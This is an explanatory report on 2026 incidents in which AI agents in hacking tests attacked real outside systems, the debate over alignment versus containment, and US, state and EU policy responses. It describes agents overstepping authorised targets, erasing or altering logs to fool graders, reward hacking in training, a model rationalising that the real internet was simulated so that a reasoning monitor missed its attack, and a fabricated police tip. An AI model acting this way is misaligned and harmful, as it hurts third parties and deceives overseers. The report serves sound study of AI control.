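The agents in all these tests had been told to hack something, even if they attacked the wrong target. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from 9 October, covers milder behaviour, some of it outside tests. Claude had exploited a simple software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that its owner had put behind a token or a fee, and bypassed the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In one case a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a police department a made-up tip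 about a homicide. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said their effects were minimal. It withheld details to protect the organisations, so outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. The known harm from all the incidents combined (stolen code and credentials, some exposed data) is small compared with the Binance theft that October.

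### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". In *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, The Record expected questions about who was liable. Laws against hacking generally assume that a person meant to break in.

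Suppose an agent copies the patients' bills from the dental practice described earlier. If a thief told it to, this is misuse, like the ShinyHunters break-ins. The agent may instead have been taking part in an exercise against an invented practice, found the real one with the same name and copied its bills, roughly as Opus 4.7 did. In that case, its operators wanted it to hack only the invented practice. Or the agent may have been ordered to leave the bills alone and copied them anyway, perhaps to raise money for the computing power that keeps it running.

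| | A criminal directs the agent | The agent overreaches on a permitted task | The agent pursues its own aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants the real break-in? | The criminal | No person | The agent |
| What is the agent trying to do? | What the criminal asked | What its operators asked, by a route they never approved | Something its operators did not ask for or had forbidden |
| Where has it happened? | Real attacks since at least 2025 | The 2026 incidents | Mainly staged experiments |
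| Most obvious remedy | Vetting users and blocking requests | Clear limits, containment, better training | Better training and a reliable way to stop the agent |

In a blog post by its alignment researchers, Anthropic defines an agent with its own aim as one that "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions", for example to protect another model. The company had found harmful behaviour in staged scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage. It found no such behaviour in the four break-ins by its own models, which kept trying to solve the exercise and never tried to hide what they had done.

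OpenAI's agents are harder to classify. Their operators had asked for a working exploit, and the agents tried to get credit for one by whatever means. Some also tried to erase or alter their own output or message logs so that the automated graders would not notice the cheating. None of the attempts that OpenAI saw changed the logs its graders and monitors read, and it found little sign that the agents were trying to fool people. This could be called overreach on the assigned task, or the agents could be said to have had their own aim of scoring well. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what AISI saw "genie behavior", which suggests a spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

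Journalists often wrote that the models had "gone rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes this description to OpenAI, but in the statement it quotes, Sam Altman mentions only "a significant security incident during evaluation". Woodward and Rogoyski object to the phrase. It fits badly here because it suggests that an agent had abandoned its task, when most of the trouble came from agents that persisted with theirs. It also draws attention away from the people who chose the task, switched off the safeguards and left a connection open.

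Whether the incidents count as loss of control depends on the definition. All the agents acted outside what their operators had authorised. AISI could stop its agents within an hour of the alert. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July but had agents on the internet again three days later, so its case comes closest to a system that operators cannot readily stop or correct. None of the incidents meets Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition, because the developers shut the agents down once they understood what was happening.

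### Why many safety researchers see a failure of alignment

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that people in AI safety have largely seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to get a model to do what its developers and users intend. In this view, agents will learn to reason covertly as they improve, so their misbehaviour will become harder to notice and do more damage.

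OpenAI's findings about training give this view some support. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward on its training tasks. A model may earn the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate software without seeing it. The agent obtained the hidden original, copied it and earned the reward, which made it more likely to try such things again. Cheating and out-of-bounds probing both increased during training runs that led to the research model.

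Anthropic tested this cause by training a model on 80 tasks that it knew were open to reward hacking, then running the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that neither the same model before this training nor the public models behaved as badly. This is good evidence that flawed training tasks can produce such behaviour, but it does not establish that they caused the real incidents. The simulations also relied on another model to make up the responses of the systems under attack.

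Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 also moved towards the alignment view. In July, the company thought its incidents were closer to operational than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that the real internet was part of the exercise. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that uploading the malicious software to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because its systems gave the year as 2026.

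By September the company doubted that this belief was sincere. Its researchers restarted the run at various points and edited what the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model shown single results from the run, without the earlier steps, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way that let it continue. The company also regretted relying so heavily on what Claude *said* it believed.

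It is less clear whether the problem grows with capability. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This apparent improvement may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic had also been reassured in July by the research model that stopped by itself. When researchers reran that episode, the model mostly carried on attacking, so the original stop may have been luck.

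### Why many security practitioners see neglected precautions

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, security practitioners have largely blamed companies for failing to take basic precautions, and do not think AI passed any new milestone in hacking. Many people in the wider technology industry were harsher and blamed the incidents on "ineptitude and negligence".

The companies' own accounts support this. OpenAI gave many agents the same login to the service they later took over, let a test continue after an alert, and restarted testing before its leaders understood that agents were communicating. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked whether the test systems were really offline, and Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of transcripts after the fact. The Claude models got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened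 if the environments had been isolated as intended. AISI admitted it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

The agents also ran without the protections that customers get. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products cut a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

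OpenAI had tried to seal its sandbox, but the agents found a previously unknown flaw in it. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) notes this as a key difference from the Anthropic cases. A company can follow every rule for setting up a network and still have unknown flaws in the software it uses.

OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But monitoring can also fail if the model's reasoning misleads the monitor. Anthropic found that a similar monitor would have missed Mythos 5's attack on PyPI, because both the model and the monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

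Poor containment explains how the agents could reach outsiders, and poor alignment explains why they attacked them. In AISI's test, every agent had internet access but 112 of the 122 runs stayed within bounds, so access alone was not enough to cause an attack. In some of the other ten runs, a misconfigured task seemed to leave the agent no legitimate solution, but in others the agent had everything it needed to solve the task. A badly aligned agent would have hurt nobody if its sandbox had held. People who favor the two readings disagree about which safeguard will keep working as models improve, and so which one should get funding.

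### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that existential risk "sucked up the oxygen". Three years later, they accepted part of each side's case. They agreed with security practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that this was primarily a security story, but disagreed that 30-year-old security methods would be enough. They argued that known techniques would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, but that more capable agents would need better ones.

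They would spend extra money on *control* before alignment. Control means limiting what an agent can do and monitoring what it does, so that it causes little harm even if its training has gone wrong. They want research into new methods, usable tools based on existing ones, and changes within companies so that staff use them. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They disagree with the safety community's assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, and would rather address specific dangers one at a time.

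Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to accidents during development, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as hacking. They still believe that bad behaviour will become visible before it becomes disastrous, and cite these agents, which hid their traces poorly and were far from causing serious harm.

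This last argument is only partly convincing. Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, but the victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and the January break-in stayed hidden until August. Agents that hid their traces well would be missing from the record. The case for control is stronger because it does not depend on knowing why the models misbehaved.

### How loss of control returned to the agenda

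On 21 July, OpenAI first described the Hugging Face attack as "an unprecedented cyber incident". Three days later, its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the attack marked "an important moment for AI safety". Anthropic took about six weeks to move from describing an operational failure to describing misalignment. AISI, which had dropped "safety" from its name the year before, wrote that it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world. It concluded that harm could come from capable agents in research settings as well as from people who misuse public models.

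The incidents added real cases to an existing concern about loss of control. In May, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) had already observed in *Reframing AI loss of control* that such risks had "gained much prominence in public discussion", including among governments. That concern had rested on theory and staged experiments, but now companies had had their code stolen and a maintainer had faced invented people. Unauthorised attacks by agents on outsiders are no longer a speculative risk, although permanent loss of control still is.

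It makes sense that the evidence came from hacking tests. Testers run them many thousands of times with safeguards off, and reward persistence and unusual solutions. Anthropic considers such tests unusually likely to produce this behaviour. Break-ins also have victims outside the laboratory who can investigate and complain, unlike cases where a model evades a simulated overseer. The focus on cybersecurity since spring probably helped bring attention back to loss of control, because it gave developers more reason to run these tests.

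Some officials continued to discuss the incidents in security terms. On 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's "sandboxing and containment architecture" and anomaly detection (Blunt Rochester (2026)). Others spoke of human survival, and in the following months legislators proposed bills and polls found widespread fear. Kapoor and Narayanan observed that warnings about existential risk and calls to slow AI down were increasingly reaching the general public.

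### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, shut down the work it knew involved the research model's family by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July. It now bars high-risk code from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and requires separate layers of isolation so that a single flaw should not let an agent escape. It is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and tests. Staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

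OpenAI also found that agents' behaviour did not always fit its categories of "safety" and "security" incidents, so the confusion over the two words had practical consequences. The company is writing a protocol that specifies which teams must respond to misaligned behaviour and who may stop an experiment.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and paused outside testing of unreleased models. It also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. It has resumed the tests under new rules. Outside testers must keep agents offline by default, check before each test that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable, and watch the agents. They must also phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement such as "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone leaves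 a connection open, and may lead the model to doubt that what it sees is real.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. However, tests without internet access resemble real attacks less closely.

These measures are mostly about containment, but both companies also promised changes to training, such as repairing or removing tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic had begun this work in the spring, when it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10 percent of them. Mythos 5 and the other models still attacked real systems, and the company suspects that remaining flaws in the tasks contributed. In August, it argued that developers needed a lawful and verifiable way to slow down together, which would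 require governments to take part.

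## What governments did, and which risks their measures cover

Most of what the Trump administration did about AI risk between April and August 2026 concerned hacking. After AI agents attacked real systems in July, the White House and members of Congress also began to address loss of control, but the only results by early December were a voluntary accord and several bills. Broader state and European laws stayed in place. Legislators had begun work on most of them before the alarm over Mythos.

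These measures apply under different conditions. Some apply to models that are good at hacking. Others apply to models that are powerful in general, which legislators usually estimate from the amount of computation used in training. A few apply only after something has gone wrong. A rule for models that are good at hacking does not cover a model that is dangerous for some other reason.

### The warning to the banks

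Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell warned bank heads at a meeting on 7 April, without issuing a rule. Bloomberg reported that they wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. In an interview quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting and said Bessent "went through the cyber risks" with the bank heads.

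Central banks mostly responded by talking to the banks they supervise. Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a roundtable of public and private participants on 1 May that Mythos could help banks fix their own flaws but could also help attackers (Bowman 2026, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*). She said that banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to it and that regulators were still considering how to supervise such tools.

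Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, thought Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*). At the end of May he said British banks had still not sorted out access to Anthropic's model, and argued that no country could handle the risk alone because banks are so closely connected. Economists at the International Monetary Fund warned that extreme losses from cyber incidents could leave banks short of funds or even insolvent.

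The banks complained about access to the model. If attackers might soon have a tool that finds flaws, a bank would want to use it on its own systems first. This was a reason to ask for a wider release, but it gave neither the banks nor their supervisors much cause to ask whether companies should build such models at all.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

By early July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to submit models for review by CAISI, the American testing centre. Kutler and Weldon cite a New York Times report that Meta was under pressure to do the same. Since June 2025, CAISI's duties have included biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking, so these agreements are broader than most of what the administration did that spring. But the assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI and AISI published in July covered only hacking.

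OpenAI was willing to go further, proposing in June that CAISI's evaluations of the most capable models become mandatory, but that CAISI have no power to "approve or block deployments", according to *The best AI bill yet may not get far* in the policy newsletter Transformer. Much of the later argument in Washington was about whether the government should be able to require tests of what a model can do, and whether it should be able to stop a model's release.

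### The order of 2 June

In May, Trump called off an executive order on frontier AI at the last minute. Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross revived it, although David Sacks opposed it, and Trump signed it on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with repairing software and testing models before release.

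#### The clearinghouse

Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and any AI companies and infrastructure operators that wanted to join. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws were real, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

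Suppose three companies' models all find the missing check in the dental practice's billing software. Without coordination, the software's maker gets three reports in three formats and has to work out that they describe the same flaw. A clearinghouse could confirm the flaw once and rank it against thousands of others. This addresses a bottleneck, since open-source projects have repaired only a small share of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them. But a clearinghouse cannot repair the flaws itself, and the order gave no new money to the volunteers who maintain much of the open-source software.

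Under the order's text, the clearinghouse deals only with software flaws. Testing models is a separate task, though the Treasury, the NSA and CISA take part in both. The Stimson Center instead describes the clearinghouse as the body that screens models before release.

CISA was also to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. The list closely resembles the examples Vance had given the company heads in the spring. But the administration had proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million, as the Stimson Center points out.

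#### Which models the order covers

Trump gave the agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.

A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. For example, a company might finish training a model on 1 March, start using it internally the same week and plan to give it to selected banks on 1 May. The government's access could then begin on 1 April. By then, the company may have used the model for a month without any official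 having seen it.

Dave Kasten, a policy analyst quoted in Transformer, called the 30 days a "reasonable compromise" but thought this earlier period raised the bigger question. He noted that Anthropic's staff had used Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it.

Review is voluntary, and the order's final text states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argued that a president could not have gone further without Congress, because no existing law clearly lets the government force companies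 to submit models.

The order is narrower than the 2025 Action Plan, which called for CAISI to test models for biological and other weapons risks as well as cyberattack risks. Under the order, only hacking ability can make a model "covered". A model that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous biological virus would not qualify unless it could also hack well. A model's deception or resistance to oversight does not count either.

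The NSA is an obvious judge because it knows more about hacking than any other American agency, but it also has an interest in the outcome, since it was reportedly using Mythos for its own offensive operations. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't easily tell whether that interest affects the agency's decisions. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Action Plan, called it "egregious" to classify the details of a voluntary system and thought the order was a step toward licensing.

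#### Prosecuting people who hack with AI

Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Prosecution suits the cases of the extortionist and the ShinyHunters affiliates described earlier, because somebody chose those victims, but not the attacks that began the following month, which nobody had ordered.

### The export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

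Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, according to the Stimson Center, Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the jailbreak gave users the hacking abilities Anthropic had tried to block, including finding unknown flaws and writing exploits for them.

On the same day, 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person lived. This included a German engineer working in California and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models available.

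The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls on both models, on conditions he had negotiated with the company. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, with tighter safeguards on Fable 5.

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licence for releasing models. The letter did not legally contradict the order, because the disclaimer applies only to one section of the order and the letter relied on export law from 2018. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) noted that the disclaimer "does not speak to export controls" and considered models covered by the order strong candidates for such controls. Hogue-Spears may therefore be right that the president could not force companies to submit models for testing,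 but the government had found a way to take a model off the market.

Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski considered this the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model rather than to chips or a model's parameters. The government published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

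An earlier export rule used training computation as a measure of general capability. The departing Biden administration announced it in January 2025, to control the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. A year later, it imposed its own export controls on a model in response to a reported security failure in two of one company's products.

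OpenAI also had to wait until 26 June for permission to release a "limited preview" of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sam Altman said that working with the government fitted the company's strategy but that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

Less than three weeks later, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The officials had considered what the public might do with the model, but the attack came from OpenAI's own tests, where the safeguards were off. Woodward and Rogoyski criticize regulation more generally for concentrating on the terms on which companies release models and paying too little attention to how they run and contain them.

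### An unpublished testing framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary testing framework, around the deadline Trump had set. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the framework's text, its metrics or the date companies would start using it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

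By then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had all disclosed that agents in their tests had attacked outsiders. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) still describes the framework as a test of hacking ability, as the June order had called for. Such a test might well have flagged OpenAI's research model as dangerous, but it would not have checked whether the sandbox was secure or whether the model tended to leave it.

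### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a two-page White House accord. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of checks on frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
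2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord addresses what went wrong that summer more directly than the June order does. A second team assigned to follow up each alert might have disagreed when OpenAI's staff let testing continue after the June alert. The accord also applies during training, so it covers the period before release, which the June order largely leaves out.

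However, the accord is much weaker than an ordinary law. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it, and "morally binding" was Trump's description. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. He again meant people who misuse AI, although the accord covers models that misbehave by themselves. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and the signatories accepted that legislators might one day turn its measures into law.

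On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order applies the new term to all AI, including software such as a bank's fraud filter. People who worry about human extinction had long used "superintelligence" to mean a future AI far more capable than any person.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed stronger powers that autumn but disagreed about who should have them. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen, 2026) describes two "kill-switch" bills, which would provide a way to stop a model in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt frontier models. A bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, would leave control of the switch to private companies. The Senate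 blocked Kennedy's bill in mid-September.

OpenAI's experience in July is an argument against relying on the company alone. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A kill switch is of little use without monitoring, because a company cannot stop an attack it has not noticed. A government department would have the same problem unless somebody were required to report signs of an attack to it.

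#### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had begun work on a broader bill before the agents' attacks. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, came out in early June, and Transformer called it the most serious AI safety bill yet. The draft would have given CAISI a budget of $100 million a year and required frontier developers to hire licensed auditors. The auditors would judge whether a company followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough to prevent a catastrophe. The draft also included work on AI's effects on jobs.

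In return, the draft would have blocked state laws on the *development* of AI models for three years, while still allowing laws on their *deployment*. Critics feared that this would stop states from strengthening their safety laws and might block some laws that protect children. Several AI safety groups opposed the draft for reasons like these, though others thought building up federal oversight quickly justified the limits on state laws.

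Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give regulatory authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors. Its supporters argued that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The June order had done nearly the opposite by putting the NSA in charge of deciding which models matter.

#### Three proposals in December

Congress had passed none of its three main proposals by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). These were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, as the most disputed part of the June draft would have.

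- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This is the kind of power that OpenAI had wanted to deny CAISI in June, and that Trump's order had disclaimed.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It had one Republican backer.

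The SAFE AI Act responds most directly to the summer's incidents. Hugging Face was a third party, and OpenAI had not intended the attack. A limit on capability growth also goes well beyond cybersecurity, and resembles what the pause letter had asked for in 2023. But most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after the law passed. The NCSC's simulated company attack had shown how much models can improve in that time, so the regulator would face very different models from those the law was written for.

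None of the bills looked likely to pass. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the principles a House task force had worked out earlier.

### State laws that began from other concerns

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, before GTG-1002 or Mythos became public. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

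The law applies based on general capability, covering developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model could contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Almost a year before the Hugging Face case, California's legislators had therefore provided for attacks that nobody ordered, though the damage in that case was far below $1 billion.

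New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

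States were also working on social harms. Duball notes that state legislatures were concentrating on AI chatbots and automated decisions, such as the screening of job applicants. These rules apply based on how someone uses a system, so they can cover simple models that would never qualify as frontier AI.

A class action in San Francisco over the July attacks accuses OpenAI of breaking California's law against computer fraud. According to Duball, the plaintiffs also use the state's frontier AI law to argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. If a court agrees, state law could settle part of the liability question before Congress does.

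### Britain and the European Union

Britain relied mainly on testing and advice. AISI tests for hacking, chemical and biological dangers, and loss of control, and it kept testing for all of these when hacking became the main public worry. The NCSC deals only with cybersecurity. It published a plan called "Cyber Shield", in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend the system in real time. Its head warned that AI would first expose organisations that had neglected basic precautions.

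The EU already had binding rules in its AI Act. According to SecureWorld, the Act's duties on general-purpose models, including documentation and cooperation with regulators, took effect in August 2025. The heaviest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to have. The European Commission's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Act also bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets rules for systems used in hiring and other sensitive areas.

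The EU had adopted the Act in 2024, so Mythos did not cause any of this. In June 2026, the Commission appointed a 60-member scientific panel to help enforce the Act, according to Transformer. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report. On paper, European rules covered more than any American measure, but they could not guarantee Europeans access to an American model, as the French president's complaint showed.

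### The December advice on encryption

Encryption protects data with mathematical problems that are too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption, so governments have been moving to "post-quantum" methods based on different problems. The change is already urgent for some data, because a thief can record a hospital's encrypted traffic now and read it once the old methods can be broken.

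In early December 2026, American officials urged a faster switch to post-quantum encryption. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026), they were responding to unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Days earlier, Anthropic had published results from one of its models on lattice cryptography, a basis for post-quantum methods. The UK's NCSC said the discoveries behind the advice were separate from Anthropic's work. The US standards agency NIST assessed Anthropic's results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

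The advice responded to a suspected weakness in encryption, regardless of whether a person or an AI found it. It does not limit what any AI company may build or release, so, like the warning to the banks, it is a measure to strengthen defences.

### Triggers and coverage compared

In the table below, "broad" means that a bill would give somebody power over dangerous models without confining it to one kind of danger.

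| Measure | Trigger | Status in December 2026 | Biological misuse | Loss of control | Social harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to US banks, April | Cyber capability | Advice | No | No | No |
| CAISI testing agreements | General capability | Voluntary | Yes | Not named | No |
| Order of 2 June and August framework | Cyber capability | Voluntary for developers | No | No | No |
| Export directive, 12 June | Incident (a jailbreak that exposed cyber capability) | Lifted on 30 June | No | No | No |
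| White House accord, September | General capability | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kill-switch bills | Incident (an emergency) | Not law | Broad | Yes | Not central |
| FRONTIER Act | General capability | Not law | Broad | Broad | Not central |
| MONITOR Act | General capability | Not law | Broad | Broad | Not central |
| SAFE AI Act | General capability; incident for liability | Discussion draft | Broad | Yes | Not central |
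| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | General capability; incident for reports | California in force; others from 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| State rules on chatbots and automated decisions | Type of use | Varies by state | No | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act | General capability; type of use | Partly in force | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AISI testing | General capability | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | No |
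| Encryption advice, December | Weakness in encryption | Advice | No | No | No |

#### Where policy narrowed to hacking

The narrowing is clearest in the American executive branch between April and August 2026. Its new measures in those months (the warning to the banks, the June order, the export directive and the August framework) covered only one risk in the table, hacking. The CAISI agreements are a partial exception, since they covered more than hacking, but their wider scope came from duties set in 2025.

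A cyber trigger and a general one can cover different models. Suppose one company trains an enormous model on scientific papers, and it is excellent at biology but poor at hacking. Another company trains a much smaller model that is excellent at hacking. The June order would cover only the small model, while SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk presumption would cover only the enormous one. In practice, the strongest models have been good at both, so a cyber threshold may also cover most of the models that worry biologists. But even when the June order covers such a model, it gives officials no reason to ask about anything except hacking.

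#### Where a cyber alarm led to wider rules

The September accord is the best example of measures widening beyond cybersecurity. It covered alignment, biology and chemistry as well as hacking, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed it after reporting break-ins by their own models. The kill-switch bills and the SAFE AI Act also deal with models that do harm without being told to. It is hard to say how much of this widening the July incidents caused, because Obernolte and Trahan's June draft already covered catastrophic risks in general.

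Federal measures that covered more risks had less force. The government used its strongest power, taking a model off the market, in response to a hacking risk. For loss of control, it had only a promise from the companies, which no agency could enforce.

#### State laws as a check on displacement

The older and broader laws did not stall or shrink after April 2026, which suggests that concern about hacking had not displaced other risks from policy generally. SB 53 stayed in force, New York kept to its plan for January 2027, and Illinois passed a law with stronger checks three months after Mythos appeared. The main threats to state laws were Trump's December 2025 order against state regulation and the clause in the June draft that would have overridden some of them, and neither came from a wish to focus on hacking.

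Biology offers better evidence of displacement, though it is not conclusive. The Action Plan called for enforceable screening of synthetic DNA orders in July 2025. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still urging Congress to require screening for synthetic DNA and RNA. That same week, Trump signed the cyber order, eight weeks after the government became alarmed about hacking. Attention to hacking may have delayed a screening law, but Congress had not passed a frontier AI law about hacking either.

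## What the press and the public worried about

The Trump administration acted on hacking more than on any other AI risk in the spring and summer of 2026. It is harder to say which risk led among journalists and the public, because "leading" can mean the risk the press mentions most often, the one that worries the most people, or the one the most people put first when they have to choose.

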